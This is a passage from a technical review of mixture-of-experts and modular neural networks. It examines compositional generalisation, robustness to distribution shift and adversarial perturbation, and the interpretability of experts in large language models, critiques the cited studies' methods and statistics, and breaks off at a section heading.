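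The best-path scores may overstate how good the learned modules were. Finding the best path requires the correct answers, which a network in use doesn't have, and with 900 paths to try, one could score well by luck. If the best path is picked separately for each example, and the 900 outputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they lie about 0.002 apart, so one would almost always come very close to the right answer, whatever the modules had learned. Running the same test with untrained modules would show how much luck contributes. The result with ready-made modules doesn't have this weakness, so the evidence that routing fails is stronger than the evidence that the learned modules were good.

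A router can fail on a new pair of operations even after training on both operations many times. If its query mixes all the inputs, it can learn a separate rule for every pair, which leaves it with no rule for a new one. Ostapenko and colleagues found that the transformer routers also let the two numbers influence the choice of module. On a scale where 1 means that each operation always uses the same module, one such run scored about 0.25, while a run with cross-attention scored about 0.92. Neither run had collapsed, so the balance of module use did not reveal the problem.

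Another test used a single layer of experts, where the right choice depends on both operations at once. The transformer encoder did best, and cross-attention did worst because it processes each input separately. A router that suits one round of selection may therefore work poorly for recombination.

### Bottlenecks and variety

Ostapenko and colleagues placed a bottleneck, a deliberate limit on what information gets through, in front of the router. The router could use only one of the five inputs at each step and had to learn which one. This considerably improved specialisation in the transformer version. The bottleneck imitates the structural oracle without supplying the answer, but it was less reliable than the oracle.

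The modules also had a bottleneck in the main experiments, where they received only the two numbers and not the names of the operations. Without this bottleneck, more operations shared the same modules. A learned attention mechanism that let each module pick two inputs worked about as well as the bottleneck set by hand.

Increasing the number of operations in the training data from three to five lowered the error on new pairs for every method. Adding more than five had no consistent benefit, and for some methods the error rose.

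More data seems to strengthen whatever solution a network's design already favours. With more examples per operation, specialisation improved for the structural oracle and for cross-attention, which already specialised well, and got worse for the concatenation and transformer routers that trained on all paths. Ostapenko and colleagues had instead expected fewer examples to encourage networks to reuse modules, because there would be too little data to learn a separate module for every pair.

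One suggestion is to use a few examples of a new task to correct the routes. *Modular meta-learning* (2018) had already done something similar, keeping the modules fixed and searching for the combination that best fits a small training set from the new task. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) adds a separate gating network that learns which modules tend to follow which. This should speed up the search when a new task resembles the old ones, but it could be a handicap when the new task needs modules in an unfamiliar order. Both approaches need some information about the new task, so they offer fast adaptation rather than robustness without retraining.

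The modules can also have a flaw that appears only when they are recombined, and that even perfect routing wouldn't fix. Jarvis and colleagues note that in Recurrent Independent Mechanisms and another modular design, Compositional Recursive Learners, modules became coupled and worked consistently only with the modules they had been combined with in training.

### When recombination should work

There is some theoretical reason to think learned modules can be recombined for unseen combinations. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug et al., 2024) proves that a learner can identify the modules behind a set of tasks without seeing an exponential number of combinations. In several complex environments, the paper's networks found modular solutions that generalised when the theory's conditions held. One condition is that the training tasks connect the modules to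 one another. If module A appears only with B, and C only with D, the data don't show how A and C fit together.

The guarantee is only that the network learns the true modules up to a linear transformation. If the true modules are A and B, a network might learn A + B and A − B instead. It can still recover A as half their sum, so recombination works, but neither learned module computes A or B alone. Success on new combinations therefore doesn't prove that the modules are interpretable.

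Building the right division into a network can greatly improve generalisation. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) considers functions that process two inputs separately, add the results and transform the sum. One example is a bell-shaped surface, which squares each input, adds the squares and takes a decaying exponential of the sum. A network with a separate channel for each input generalised far outside its training range, and each channel had learned a quadratic curve. However, the network's division matched the function's exactly, which is the condition Jarvis and colleagues found necessary for full separation in linear networks.

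Dense networks may not need explicit modules to handle new combinations if their training data are varied enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard networks learn to handle new combinations as data and model size increase, if the training tasks cover the range of possible tasks well enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that in vision models the variety of combinations matters, not the amount of data. Similarly, the module networks of D'Amario and colleagues gained nothing from ten times as many examples of the same combinations.

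### Are the combinations really new?

Networks may pass some tests of recombination without recombining anything. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) points out that two different sequences of operations can amount to the same function. For example, sorting a word's letters and then picking the most common one gives the same result as picking that letter first and then sorting. A network that has learned one sequence can therefore pass a test on the other.

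Small dense transformers trained on sequences of six string operations had close to zero accuracy when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and roughly 80% accuracy when every test sequence had one. When the operations were random one-to-one letter substitutions, which almost never produce equivalents, models trained only on final outputs got 0% of new sequences right, even for sequences of two operations. Models that also learned from the intermediate results were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, but they became less accurate as each operation's positions differed more between training and testing.

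The same objection applies to part of Ostapenko and colleagues' test. Four of their 15 operations ignore the first of their two inputs. One of these, for example, takes the sine of the second input. When it comes second in a pair, the answer is the sine of the first number, whatever the first operation was. A network can then answer correctly on a held-out pair by treating it like a familiar one. This makes the test easier, so it doesn't explain the learned routers' poor results, but it may have inflated the scores of every network that did well.

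*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) shows that new combinations can still be hard. It trains one network to generate the weights of another from a few examples of a puzzle in which rows of coloured cells change according to a rule. On ten new combinations of familiar rules, the generated networks produced almost no exact solutions. Exact solutions were more common on single rules that were entirely new.

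Language models that write out their steps do better. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one on string problems that combine 24 operations with ten patterns for passing results between steps. The operations resemble modules and the patterns resemble routes between them, although both are skills of a single model rather than sub-networks with their own parameters. The model first learned from three-step worked solutions. It then practised by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was correct.

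| Training | Accuracy on new four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 4.8% |
| Plus practice on single operations | 14.8% |
| Plus practice on three-step problems | 42.6% |

Kong and colleagues also removed eight of the operations from the training problems. Adding them back one at a time, in isolation, did little for accuracy on longer problems, whereas adding combinations that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. When they removed one of the patterns for passing results, accuracy fell on new problems that needed it, and adding simple combinations that used it restored most of the lost accuracy.

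## Do mixture-of-experts models hold up better on shifted data?

On real photographs and text, MoE networks are usually more accurate than dense networks after a distribution shift. But they also tend to be more accurate on familiar data, and many comparisons don't measure how much accuracy each network loses under the shift.

### Recognising objects in a new style

Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) claim in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* that experts help with new kinds of image. They used DomainBed, a collection of image-classification datasets that each contain several domains. One dataset, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A network trains on three of these domains and is tested on the fourth, and its score is averaged over the four choices of test domain.

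Their network, GMoE, starts from a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In two of the transformer's 12 layers, six experts replace the feed-forward part, and each patch goes through two of those experts. The transformer has already been trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and every expert begins as a copy of the feed-forward part it replaces.

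The router compares vectors by direction and ignores their length. Li and colleagues wanted it to sort patches by visual attributes, such as trunks and ears. They worried that an ordinary router would sort patches by style, because a patch from a clip-art elephant may resemble other clip art more than it resembles a photographed elephant.

Their argument for experts is based on those attributes. Grey skin is enough to identify an elephant in photographs, but a line drawing lacks grey skin and still shows the trunk, tusks and large ears. Recognising parts involves conditional rules, such as "if this patch shows teeth, apply a shape filter". An MoE layer has the same form, since the router can check the condition and an expert can carry out the operation.

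Li and colleagues formalise this with an "alignment value", where lower is better. For a router and N experts it is

(N + 1) · (examples needed to learn the hardest part)

Suppose a rule has six cases that take 1,000 examples each to learn separately, and a single feed-forward network needs 20,000 examples to learn all six. If the router's part is no harder to learn than a single case, the alignment value is 40,000 with one expert, 7,000 with six and 21,000 with 20. They prove that a network copes with the shift if it has at least as many training examples as its alignment value for a rule that holds in both the training and the test data, and fails if it has enough for a rule that holds only in the training data.

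The proof assumes that the training images already cover the features in the test images. It also assumes that the parts learn one after another from correct intermediate answers, which Li and colleagues call impractical. More seriously, the argument doesn't explain why training would favour tusks over skin, because "if this patch shows skin, check whether it is grey" is also a conditional rule, and an MoE layer suits it just as well.

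The measured accuracies on unseen domains are nevertheless consistent. ResNet-50 is an older dense design of similar size.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | ResNet-50 | Dense transformer | GMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style | 85.7 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| OfficeHome | Style | 67.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 47.2 | 42.0 | 48.5 |
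| DomainNet | Style | 41.2 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| SVIRO | Car model | 85.7 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Camelyon | Hospital | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| FMOW | World region | 40.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

GMoE beats the dense transformer on all eight datasets, typically by about two points. Its largest lead, 6.5 points, is on TerraIncognita, where the dense transformer does unusually badly. GMoE is only 1.3 points ahead of ResNet-50 there.

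### A higher score or a smaller drop?

That table has no scores on familiar domains, so it can't show whether GMoE's scores drop less on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues ran another experiment that allows this comparison, in which they trained networks only on the paintings in DomainNet, then tested them on new paintings and on five other styles. The last three columns below are calculated from their results.

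| Network | New paintings | Average of other styles | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 43.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 63.4 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 45.2% |
| Dense transformer | 69.0 | 31.4 | 37.6 | 45.5% |
| GMoE | 69.3 | 31.9 | 37.4 | 46.0% |

GMoE scores 0.3 points higher than the dense transformer on paintings and about 0.5 higher on the other styles, so the two lose almost the same number of points under the shift. The number of points lost can mislead, because ResNet-101 loses the fewest in the table but scores lower than both transformers on paintings and on the other styles.

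Li and colleagues go further and conclude that the gain is much larger under shift. They report that GMoE improves on ResNet-50 by 10.5% on paintings and by 42.3% on the other styles. But the second figure is an average of relative improvements, and about two thirds of it comes from one style, quick line drawings, where accuracy rises from 2.2% to 5.3%. In percentage points, GMoE's lead over ResNet-50 is 6.6 on paintings and only 4.9 on the other styles.

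### What else could explain GMoE's lead?

GMoE has 33.8 million parameters and the dense transformer has 21.7 million, although they need almost the same amount of computation per image. The extra parameters might help whether or not the experts specialise. Pre-training is a less likely explanation for the gap, because both networks start from the same kind of ImageNet training. But the results may not carry over to experts trained from scratch.

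The length of training matters more than the experts do, at least on DomainNet. Tripling the number of training steps raised the dense transformer from 42.4% to 47.1% and GMoE from 44.6% to 48.7%. (The ResNet-50 score in the first table comes from the shorter training, which exaggerates how far the transformers are ahead of it on that dataset.)

SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many points in training, can also produce much of the same benefit. On the first five datasets in the table, the dense transformer averages 65.5% without SWAD and 67.4% with it, while GMoE averages 67.9% without it. A dense network can therefore get nearly four fifths of the improvement without a router or experts. With SWAD added to both, GMoE's lead shrinks to 1.1 points.

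Some direct evidence supports the attribute explanation. Li and colleagues trained GMoE on pictures of birds with labelled body parts and found that the router tended to send similar parts, such as the left and right wings, to the same expert, even though the network never saw the part labels in training. However, this is evidence only about routing.

### Features that only some domains share

Many methods for unseen domains push a network to represent each class the same way in every training domain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement is too strict. Photographs and paintings of a dog may share colours that sketches lack. If the network must represent all three the same way, it has to discard colour, even though colour would help with a new domain that resembles paintings.

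They prove that adding a domain cannot raise the best value of an objective that rewards information about the class and penalises differences between domains. This is because each new domain adds penalties, which cannot be negative. The proof concerns the training domains, so it doesn't imply that training on more domains makes a network worse on an unseen domain.

Their method, MESSI, applies the penalty separately to each of six experts. The penalty on an expert is stronger when the router uses that expert for the same class in both domains:

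weight = σ(αρ₁) · σ(αρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the expert's average routing weights for the class in the two domains, σ is the sigmoid function and α sets the sharpness. With α = 4, which Nguyen and colleagues use in one experiment, an expert with routing weights of 0.9 for photographed dogs and 0.8 for painted dogs gets a penalty weight of 0.94. But σ(0) is 0.5, so an expert that never handles dogs still gets 0.25. The penalty therefore applies to every expert, and its weight varies at most fourfold.

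On four DomainBed datasets, the dense transformer averages 61.9% accuracy, GMoE 64.2% and MESSI 66.2%. GMoE's lead over the dense transformer again depends heavily on TerraIncognita and is only about one point on the other three. MESSI adds fewer parameters than GMoE, so size doesn't explain its higher average.

Domain labels might, because MESSI's penalty needs to know which domain each training image came from. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on PACS with versions of the same MoE architecture:

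| Penalty on differences between domains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1 |
| All pairs of domains | 87.1 |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 87.0 |
| Pairs weighted by routing | 89.0 |
| Pairs weighted by routing, plus penalties for indecisive and uneven routing | 90.9 |

Using domain labels indiscriminately lowers the score by two points, so the labels alone don't produce the gain. Weighting the pairs by routing removes that drop, but it adds nothing further unless the network also has penalties that make its routing decisive and balanced. The complete method scores 1.8 points higher than the plain MoE, with a reported error of 0.7. The plain MoE scores 2.9 points above the dense transformer's 86.2%, so it accounts for most of the improvement over a dense network.

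A test on wildlife camera images gives better evidence of a smaller drop in performance. The networks trained on images from 243 camera locations, then had to sort images from both familiar and new locations into 182 categories, mostly species. The score, macro F1, weights rare and common species equally. OMoE is a mixture-of-experts design that makes the experts' outputs perpendicular to each other.

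| Network | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMoE | 47.3 | 26.7 | 20.6 | 56% |
| OMoE | 47.3 | 28.0 | 19.3 | 59% |
| MESSI | 51.1 | 33.2 | 18.0 | 65% |

MESSI beats GMoE by 3.9 points at familiar locations and by 6.5 at new ones, so its performance drops less when the location changes. But all three networks in the test are MoEs, so the results show that one way of training experts is more robust than another. Without a dense network for comparison, they can't show that having experts helps.

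MESSI also held up better as the training data became more varied. Nguyen and colleagues used rotated, coloured digits and increased the number of domains while keeping the number of training images fixed. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the highest possible accuracy is about 75%. MESSI peaked at 75.3% with nine domains and scored 73.5% with 17. None of the networks that applied the penalty to all domains exceeded 72.0%, and the one with the strongest penalty fell from 67.7% to 59.8%.

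Their measurements also weaken the attribute explanation for GMoE. On OfficeHome, the outputs of GMoE's experts had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, compared with 0.01 for MESSI's experts. About half of GMoE's experts received almost no routing weight. GMoE's experts began as identical copies and seem to have stayed nearly interchangeable, so specialisation is unlikely to explain its lead over dense networks.

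### Text from outside the training sources

*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) compared dense and MoE language models trained on the same English books, news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. The MoE models had 512 experts in every other layer and used two of them for each token. The models were tested on new text from the same sources and on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and film subtitles.

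The MoE models predicted text better on every source than dense models trained with a similar amount of computation. Artetxe and colleagues estimated that a dense model would need 8 to 16 times as much computation to match an MoE model on text from the training sources, but only 2 to 4 times as much on the Pile.

So MoEs keep an advantage on shifted data, but a much smaller one. On familiar text, for example, an MoE trained with 10 units of computation might match a dense model trained with 80. On the Pile, it might only match one trained with 20 to 40, so the 80-unit dense model would do better there. This calculation is rough because the ranges cover models of several sizes, but it suggests that an MoE is less robust than a dense model that does equally well on familiar text.

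The advantage was largest on text close to the training data, such as web pages, and nearly vanished on mathematics problems, where the largest MoE had a perplexity of 7.63 and its dense counterpart 7.66. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and lower is better.) The MoE also used about 30% more computation in training.

Parameter count could explain this pattern. The largest MoE has 1.1 trillion parameters, while its dense counterpart has 6.7 billion. The extra parameters could store more facts and phrases from the training sources, which would help most with text that resembles those sources. Artetxe and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They also tested only one MoE design, which is much coarser than current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

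They also trained the models further on particular tasks, which tests whether modular networks adapt easily. The table compares the 207-billion-parameter MoE with a dense model that took a similar amount of compute to train. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. In WinoGrande, it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to, and in BoolQ it answers yes-or-no questions.

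| Task | Dense, before | Dense, after | MoE, before | MoE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 58.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 | 42.2 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 50.4 |
| BoolQ | 58.7 | 79.6 | 54.2 | 77.5 |

On two of these tasks, the MoE started ahead, but further training made it much worse. Artetxe and colleagues updated all the parameters, using the same settings as for the dense models. They suggest that updating only the experts, or only the rest of the network, might work better. So having experts doesn't guarantee easy adaptation, though a different training method might still allow it.

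### A gate over separately trained experts

Experts can also train entirely apart. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, train one language model on each domain, freeze them all, and then train a small router, which they call a gate. The gate weights the probability that each expert k gives to a text x:

π(x) = Σ g(x, k) · πₖ(x)

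They train a gate to work on any mixture of the training domains. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the mixture towards the domains where the system does worst. In their theory the worst mixture always consists of a single domain, so training the gate amounts to minimising the error on the hardest domain.

A gate can't combine experts well across different domains if its weights don't depend on the text. Suppose there are two domains with no texts in common and a perfect expert for each. Fixed weights of one half give every text half the probability it should have, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its loss. Any other fixed weights add more than that on one of the domains. A gate that weights the experts by the text's domain can avoid this added loss.

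Cortes and colleagues prove that a single network trained on the mixture has a similar limitation. Its average error across domains can't be lower than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the domains are. The researchers interpret this as interference between domains.

Their main test uses two contradictory domains made of ten-token sequences. Each number is one higher than the last in domain A and one lower in domain B. They varied the share of A in the test data from 0 to 100%. The gated system beat dense networks trained on an even mixture at every share, including a dense network with 1.5 times as many parameters. They then retrained dense networks on the exact mixture used in each test. The gated system still did better when A made up between about 30% and 70% of the data, but the retrained networks did better when nearly all the data came from one domain.

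This setting is close to ideal for the gate, because each expert has learned one complete rule and the test contains no new rules. The theory also explains less of the result than it seems to. The divergence between p domains is at most log p for a whole text. For two domains that is 0.69, or 0.07 per token here. After the first two numbers, a dense network has all the information it needs to continue the sequence, so any further loss comes from the difficulty of learning both rules in a very small network, not from an unavoidable conflict between them.

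The gate also has the advantage of reading the entire sequence before it sets the weights. A model that writes text one token at a time can't do that. Cortes and colleagues therefore trained a second router to imitate the gate using only the preceding tokens, and it did almost as well on this task.

They trained three experts on real text: Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages. The complete system and the two networks they compared it with each had about 20 million parameters.

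| System | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Dense network | 5.133 |
| MoE trained on all the data together | 5.080 |
| Separate experts with a gate | 4.994 |

The ordinary MoE achieves a little over a third of the improvement. The rest depends on training the experts separately, which requires data already sorted by domain. With three domains and texts of 128 tokens, interference in the theoretical sense can explain at most log 3 / 128, or about 0.009 per token, of the 0.139 gap between the dense network and the gated system.

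Averaging is another possible explanation, because the gated system runs three complete language models on every text and combines their predictions. Combining three models that were all trained on the mixed data might also work better than using one, but the comparison doesn't include that setup, so it can't separate the benefit of specialised experts from that of combining several models.

The mixture-of-experts model's lead shrank somewhat in a larger test, where three experts of 1.6 billion parameters reached a loss of 4.734 and a dense network of the same total size reached 4.829. Both losses are high for models this large, with perplexities over 100, which suggests that neither model had trained for long.

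Cortes and colleagues also tested the small systems on seven mixtures of the three domains and concluded that the gate was more robust. The gated system's loss was lower than the dense network's on every mixture, by 0.10 to 0.18. But its loss varied by 0.30 between the easiest and hardest mixtures, compared with 0.32 for the dense network, so the gate improved the predictions without making them much less sensitive to the mixture. None of the mixtures included a new domain, so the test covers only a mild kind of shift.

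### Adding experts as the data change

A network that keeps training on changing data can gradually lose its ability to learn. Kim (2025), in *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts*, tries to prevent this by adding new experts at intervals.

In one experiment, Kim divided a set of small photographs into ten parts and added one part to the training data every 50,000 steps. Networks that gained two or four small experts each time kept almost the same training accuracy to the end. A fixed-size network started higher but eventually fell below them. Three other ways of adding or renewing parameters didn't prevent the decline, and neither did adding one larger expert at a time, so extra parameters alone don't explain the result. However, Kim measured this accuracy on the training images, so it doesn't show how well the networks recognise new ones.

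The second experiment used Craftax, a game whose stages differ in appearance and in what the player must do. Kim gave an agent a second expert in each MoE layer halfway through training. On average over three runs, this agent scored higher than agents that had their full capacity from the start. In one episode that Kim examined, the router shifted its weight to the new expert as soon as the agent entered a dungeon. The causal argument predicts this kind of division. But Kim didn't compare this method with another way of adding parameters in this experiment, so the benefit may have come from fresh parameters rather than from routing.

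### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to cause an error. It differs from an ordinary distribution shift because the attacker searches for the weaknesses of a particular network. In an MoE, those weaknesses can include the router.

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of image classifiers with MoE layers. Under ordinary training, the experts helped little or not at all against attacks. They helped mainly with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images. A single MoE layer late in the network then improved accuracy under attack without reducing it on normal images. The experts add parameters, so extra capacity could explain some of the improvement.

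Some individual experts were more accurate under attack than the full network with its router. In networks with 4 or 16 experts, using one fixed expert for every image gave an accuracy of about 25% in the best cases, up to 7.5 points above the ordinary classifier. Pavlitska and colleagues chose these experts by their results on the attacked test images, which probably overstates their accuracy a little. The robust experts appeared when the balancing penalty had failed and the router sent most images to only a few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts were more robust because they received more of the adversarial training. If so, the robustness came from this routing collapse rather than from experts specializing in different images. The learned router often failed to make use of the robust experts.

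## What do the experts in large language models specialise in?

Early analyses of MoE language models disagreed about what the experts do. "Mixtral of Experts" found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it, in a model with eight experts per layer. "OpenMoE" found that routing depended mainly on the token itself, whatever its context. "OLMoE" reported that texts from different domains used different experts, in a model with 64 experts per layer. Herbst and colleagues describe a debate over whether experts handle broad subjects, such as biology or code, or particular tokens or points of grammar.

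Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suggest that Mixtral's experts specialise little because they probably began as copies from a dense model, and OpenMoE's because the model hadn't trained for long enough. The choice of layer matters too. They traced the word "apple" through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, once in an everyday context and once in code. In the first layer, the word went to mostly the same experts both times, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. Researchers who look at early layers will therefore tend to find experts that specialise in tokens, while those who look at later layers will find that context matters.

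Experts also specialise in particular parts of speech, as Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) found in six models in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether routing depends on meaning by comparing the experts used when a word has the same sense in two sentences with those used when its senses differ. They stated their conclusion in the title of an earlier version, *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (2025).

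These analyses describe only which tokens reach an expert. Later work has also examined neurons, outputs and groups of experts.

### Toy models with more and smaller experts

The hope that experts would be interpretable rests partly on the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, which compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. In the main comparison, every network had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network had all 20 dimensions in one block, while the MoEs divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts held fewer features per dimension, which means less superposition. The dense network reconstructed its input slightly better, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

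Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser networks are more monosemantic, but this comparison hardly varies sparsity. The three MoEs ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the fraction of active experts stayed between 0.2 and 0.25. The models differed mainly in how finely the network was divided.

The scoring formula may also exaggerate the trend. It takes a weighted sum of the experts' features per dimension and divides it by the number of active experts. This is correct if each weight is the expert's chance of being selected, because those chances add up to the number of active experts. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe the weights as average routing weights, which add up to 1. In that case, the division by itself would halve the score of the network with two active experts and cut the score of the network with five to a fifth.

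Another set of experiments did make routing sparser, by running one expert out of one, two or three. Superposition generally fell, but each expert stayed the same size, so the largest network had six dimensions in total for three features, while the dense one had two. The extra capacity could explain part of the improvement.

### Looking for single-concept neurons

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. They used probes, which are small classifiers used to detect a concept from a network's internal numbers, and limited each probe to a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the network has probably not spread that concept over many neurons.

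They tested six dense models and six MoEs on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 features of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained each probe on three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of a probe's detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds) and equals 1 only if both are perfect.

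The best single neuron in an MoE often scored nearly as well as a larger group of neurons, while dense models did much worse with one neuron than with many. OLMoE clearly beat OLMo-7B, a dense relative that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Sparser MoEs also did better than Mixtral, the least sparse in the study.

The method favours MoEs, though. For every concept, Herbst and colleagues trained one probe per layer of a dense model but one per expert in each layer of an MoE, and kept the best one. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it. The last two columns below are calculated from their description, and the final one assumes the router uses all experts equally.

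| Model | Experts active | Networks searched per concept | Test tokens per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 |

Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose 100 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B each have a neuron that is right 85% of the time. With 78 test tokens per expert, the highest score would typically be about 94%. If all 32 layers of the dense model had a neuron that good, the highest score would be only about 87%, because each layer has far more test tokens. This matters if Herbst and colleagues used the same test scores to choose the best probe, and they don't describe a separate set of tokens for that choice. The sparser models also have more candidates and fewer test tokens for each, so this inflation could produce some of the trend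 with sparsity.

Testing only routed tokens can also unbalance the two classes, which are equally common before the filtering. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert show the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 0.95 without using the neuron. Herbst and colleagues chose the filter deliberately, to measure what the expert represents after the router's coarse sorting. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it can favour the experts in a comparison with the dense model, which has no router to sort its tokens first.

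Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that responds to subscripts in physics papers and also to recipes would pass the subscript test, because physics papers contain no recipes.

So the probing results are consistent with cleaner neurons in MoEs, but they don't measure how much cleaner. A fairer test would choose each neuron on one set of tokens and score it on another, and would count an expert's neurons as inactive on tokens the router doesn't send to that expert.

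### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then moved from neurons to experts, and asked a language model to describe what each one does. They ran two million tokens of varied text through the models, in snippets of 32 tokens. For each expert they ranked the snippets by the largest contribution it made to the residual stream at any token, measured as

routing weight × length of the expert's output vector

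They kept the top 40 snippets for each expert. The labelling model, Gemini 3 Flash, received 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second copy of the model then received the label, 10 more of the expert's top snippets and 10 from other experts in the same layer, and had to identify which snippets fitted the label.

They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8. Many of the roles are strikingly narrow:

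| Expert | What it appears to do |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Continue chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 14 | Supply the terms of role-playing games |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Close brackets in LaTeX formulas |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | Continue phrases after words such as "and" |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Complete the names of Iranian provinces and districts |

From such cases Herbst and colleagues conclude that both camps are partly wrong, because experts perform narrow tasks, often within one domain.

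The bracket expert's specialism is clearer from its outputs than from its inputs. The researchers grouped the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of related tokens and measured how far each expert's mix of clusters differed from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bracket expert scored 0.07 on the tokens it received and 0.35 on the tokens it made more likely. It receives almost any kind of token that the layer processes, but it makes a small set of closing symbols more likely.

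Herbst and colleagues also use these scores to argue against broad specialisation. In OLMoE's late layers, outputs looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But merging clusters can only hide differences between two distributions, so finer clusters will nearly always give higher scores. The 10 coarse clusters also don't correspond to subjects. One consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", and economics gets its own cluster only when there are 1,000, so an expert for economics would have scored low with 10 clusters too.

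### How well do the labels fit ordinary text?

The labels describe what each expert does when it is most active. Two million tokens make 62,500 snippets, and the labelling and scoring used only the 40 on which an expert was most active. If OLMoE uses its experts evenly, each one processes about 250,000 of those tokens, so a label could fit all 40 snippets and still miss nearly everything the expert does.

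A label can also be wrong despite a high score. An OLMoE expert in layer 9 was labelled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures", with a score of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues looked more closely and found that it responds to fragments of spelling, such as "iy" and "uru", that are common in transliterated names. It also responds to the "uru" in GuruFocus, an American website. Anyone relying on the label would wrongly expect the expert to deal with geography or culture.

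Lasy and colleagues repeated the labelling method under harder conditions. Their positive examples could contain any token the router had sent to the expert, not only those with the strongest responses. Only 15% of the examples were positive, which is close to how often an expert is active, and the scoring model had to find a real match in context. The average score was 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.26 for answering "active" every time. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero.

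The scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common the positives are. A label that correctly identifies 80% of the positives and wrongly accepts 20% of the negatives has an F1 of 0.80 when there are equal numbers of each. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the same label produces 12 correct detections and 17 false ones, so its F1 falls to 0.55. The remaining fall, from 0.55 to between 0.3 and 0.4, needs another explanation, such as the stricter scoring or the use of ordinary tokens.

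Lasy and colleagues hypothesise that each expert handles several unrelated topics, which they call superposed specialisation. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster if it has a single coherent topic, and into about 16.6 if they are assigned at random. The average was 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, so the experts are somewhat more coherent than chance but far from having one topic each. One expert, for example, responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

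Requiring all 20 features to fall in one of 50 clusters is a strict test, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several clusters. The hypothesis also leads to better labels. When the labelling model received examples grouped by feature, the average scores rose to 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. These labels are long, since each may have to cover dozens of features. Even so, with one version of the method on gpt-oss-20b, experts were active on fewer than half of the examples that their labels picked out.

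### Does the expert promote what its label predicts?

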